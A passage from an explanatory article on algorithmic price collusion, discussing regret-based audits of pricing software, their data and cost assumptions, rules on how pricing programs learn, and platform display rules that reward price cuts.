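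A reward-punishment scheme cannot meet this condition. If fear of a price war keeps both sellers in the standard duopoly at the monopoly price, each has a regret of 0.074 per period, which is what it could have gained by undercutting. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores any retaliation that undercutting would have provoked.

Sellers that charge high prices by mistake also have regret, so the audit can catch both genuine and spurious collusion. In Baek and colleagues' model, for example, each seller has a regret of 0.0625 when both charge the monopoly price.

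The audit has to cover every seller. In the earlier example of a seller that sets its price by lottery, the rival that learns to charge 0.99 has almost no regret. The seller running the lottery could earn far more by undercutting 0.99 whenever it draws the high price, so only an audit of that seller would reveal the problem.

The result also depends on where the authority sets the pass mark. In Hartline, Long and Zhang's framework, a seller whose true regret is at or below the mark passes with high probability if it has recorded enough data. A seller whose regret is more than twice the mark, even at the most favourable plausible cost, fails with high probability. There is no guarantee in between. When Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners both charged 1.78, the most profitable undercut would have gained 0.032 in one period. They should fail with a pass mark of 0.01 but might pass with one of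 0.02.

### The records an audit needs

An auditor has to estimate what a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. In the 2024 version, the seller records for each period the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability its program gave each price. Every price must have some chance of being used. If the shop above charged 3 on 5% of busy days, the auditor would count each sale on those days 20 times to estimate sales at 3 over all busy days. This gives the right answer on average, but 100 busy days would include only about five days at that price.

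Hartline, Long and Zhang show how to add these experiments to any program that already prices well, but experimenting reduces profit. In the standard duopoly, a seller that chose at random among the usual 15 prices in 5% of periods would lose about 1% of its profit if its rival charged the competitive price.

The 2025 version of the audit by Hartline and colleagues no longer requires firms to try every price. Firms may have good reasons to avoid some prices, as when a shop prefers 2.99 to 3.00, and many cannot report exact probabilities. The new audit uses pessimistic regret, which is the highest regret compatible with the data when some prices are untried. If a shop sold 100 units at 2.99, it would have sold at most 100 at 3.00, so charging 3.00 would have raised its profit by at most 1.00.

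This helps a seller less if its records have large gaps. The example shop never charged 3, and on quiet days it sold 12 units at 2. Its records cannot rule out that it would also have sold 12 at 3 and doubled its profit. The shop would fail the test for lack of evidence, even if its prices were competitive.

The 2025 paper also strengthens the case against the weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret. In a market where neither seller has private information, one seller can manipulate a common type of learning program into charging high prices much of the time. Both sellers then earn more than they would in a correlated equilibrium, yet both can have almost no best-in-hindsight regret.

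### Passing with a false cost

A seller's regret depends on its costs, which the auditor may not know. The audit therefore uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller's regret smallest. If the shop's cost were 1.6 instead of 1, selling 7 units at 4 would earn 16.8 on a busy day, the same as selling 12 units at 3. Charging 2 would still be best on quiet days, so the shop's regret would be zero. If the auditor knew that the cost was no higher than 1.2, the regret would be at least 1 a day and the shop could fail the audit.

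In the standard duopoly, a collusive price of 1.78 would look competitive if each seller's cost were about 1.35 instead of the true cost of 1. An auditor who could not rule out the higher cost might therefore clear both sellers.

Algorithms that charge supracompetitive prices can pass the audit even if no one lies about costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang trained Q-learners that knew their true costs and settled at supracompetitive prices. The audit found high regret when it considered only costs close to the true one, but low regret when it also allowed costs far above it. They conclude that authorities may also have to investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry, as they would under the rule of reason.

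The 2024 model also assumes that each seller's cost is fixed, which makes it difficult to apply when costs change. A fuel station's wholesale cost changes constantly, but an auditor with good wholesale data could adjust for that. Adjusting would be harder for a landlord or an airline, because the real cost of filling a flat or a seat today includes losing the chance of a better price later.

Some sellers that most people would not call colluders would also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller can fail to find its best price without colluding, but they think it is fair to require better programs because good ones exist. They also object to programs that account for rivals' reactions and settle on prices that are not best for the current period. Banning such programs would be close to the order that Breyer thought a court could not give.

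The harm may be small in some cases. In the earlier example based on Brown and MacKay's work, the slower seller, which counts on its rival to follow, has a regret of only about 0.002, or 0.4% of its profit. It would probably pass a test with a reasonable threshold, although its prices are slightly above the competitive level.

### Changing how programs learn

Authorities could instead try to prevent high prices by regulating how programs learn, for example by requiring them to learn from the profits they would have earned at other prices. In Asker and colleagues' simulations, this brought prices close to the competitive level when the programs could not punish price cuts.

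A seller would need its rivals' current prices to do this, and those prices could also help a patient program punish undercutting. The seller would also need a good model of demand, and small sellers might have too little data to build one. A less demanding rule would require programs only to assume that a lower price sells at least as much, which also reduced prices in those simulations.

A regulator could also attach a second program to each seller's software. Hartline, Wang and Zhang describe Chassang and Ortner's proposal for a "pricing wrapper", which monitors a pricing program and ensures that the two together have low regret. The seller could keep its own software, but the wrapper would sometimes have to override it, including when the seller had information the wrapper lacked. If the wrapper guaranteed only low best-in-hindsight regret, a rival might still be able to manipulate it.

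Separating programs that have trained together looks less promising, because Calvano and colleagues' rematched agents raised their prices again once they could learn. In a real market the rivals stay the same, so regulators would have to make firms replace or reset their programs repeatedly. Each time, firms would lose what their software had learned about demand, along with any learned collusion. Luo and colleagues also found collusion between programs that had never trained together, so even frequent replacement might not be enough.

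An outright ban on pricing software would require no test. Hartline, Wang and Zhang count San Francisco's 2024 rent-setting ordinance as such a ban and object that bans also exclude programs that increase competition. For instance, renters could lose the lower rents that Calder-Wang and Kim found at buildings with pricing software during the recession.

### Rewarding price cuts on a platform

Online marketplaces can influence prices without inspecting any seller's software, because they decide which products buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give extra exposure to sellers that cut their prices. In its simulations with Q-learners, these rules could help both buyers and the platform, but large gains sometimes required the platform to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

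In the standard duopoly, showing buyers only the cheaper seller, regardless of past prices, would not deter collusion between sellers with the usual discount factor of 0.95. Suppose the platform does this, and shows each seller to half the buyers if their prices are equal. Colluding sellers would do best at a price of about 1.80, each earning 0.276 per period. A seller that undercut slightly would earn 0.552 once, then nothing more if both priced at cost for ever after. Collusion therefore lasts if the discount factor is at least 0.5, compared with 0.39 when buyers see both sellers.

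Now suppose a seller that wins the display keeps it until its rival's price is more than 0.30 lower. After undercutting, it can charge 1.30 in every later period, because the rival would have to sell below its cost of 1 to take the display back. The seller then earns 0.283 per period, compared with 0.276 from colluding, so undercutting is more profitable however patient the seller is.

Hiding one product hurts the buyers who would have preferred it. By the demand formula, buyers who see only one product at 1.30 are about as well off as buyers who see both at the competitive price of 1.473. The rule would therefore help buyers a lot if the sellers were colluding at 1.925, but almost not at all if they were already competing. It also protects the displayed seller from honest competition, because a more efficient newcomer willing to charge 1.05 could not displace a seller charging 1.30.

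A platform could adopt such a rule without knowing the sellers' costs or reading their programs. But the rule works only where someone controls what buyers see, and no one controls what drivers see when they choose between two fuel stations on the same road.
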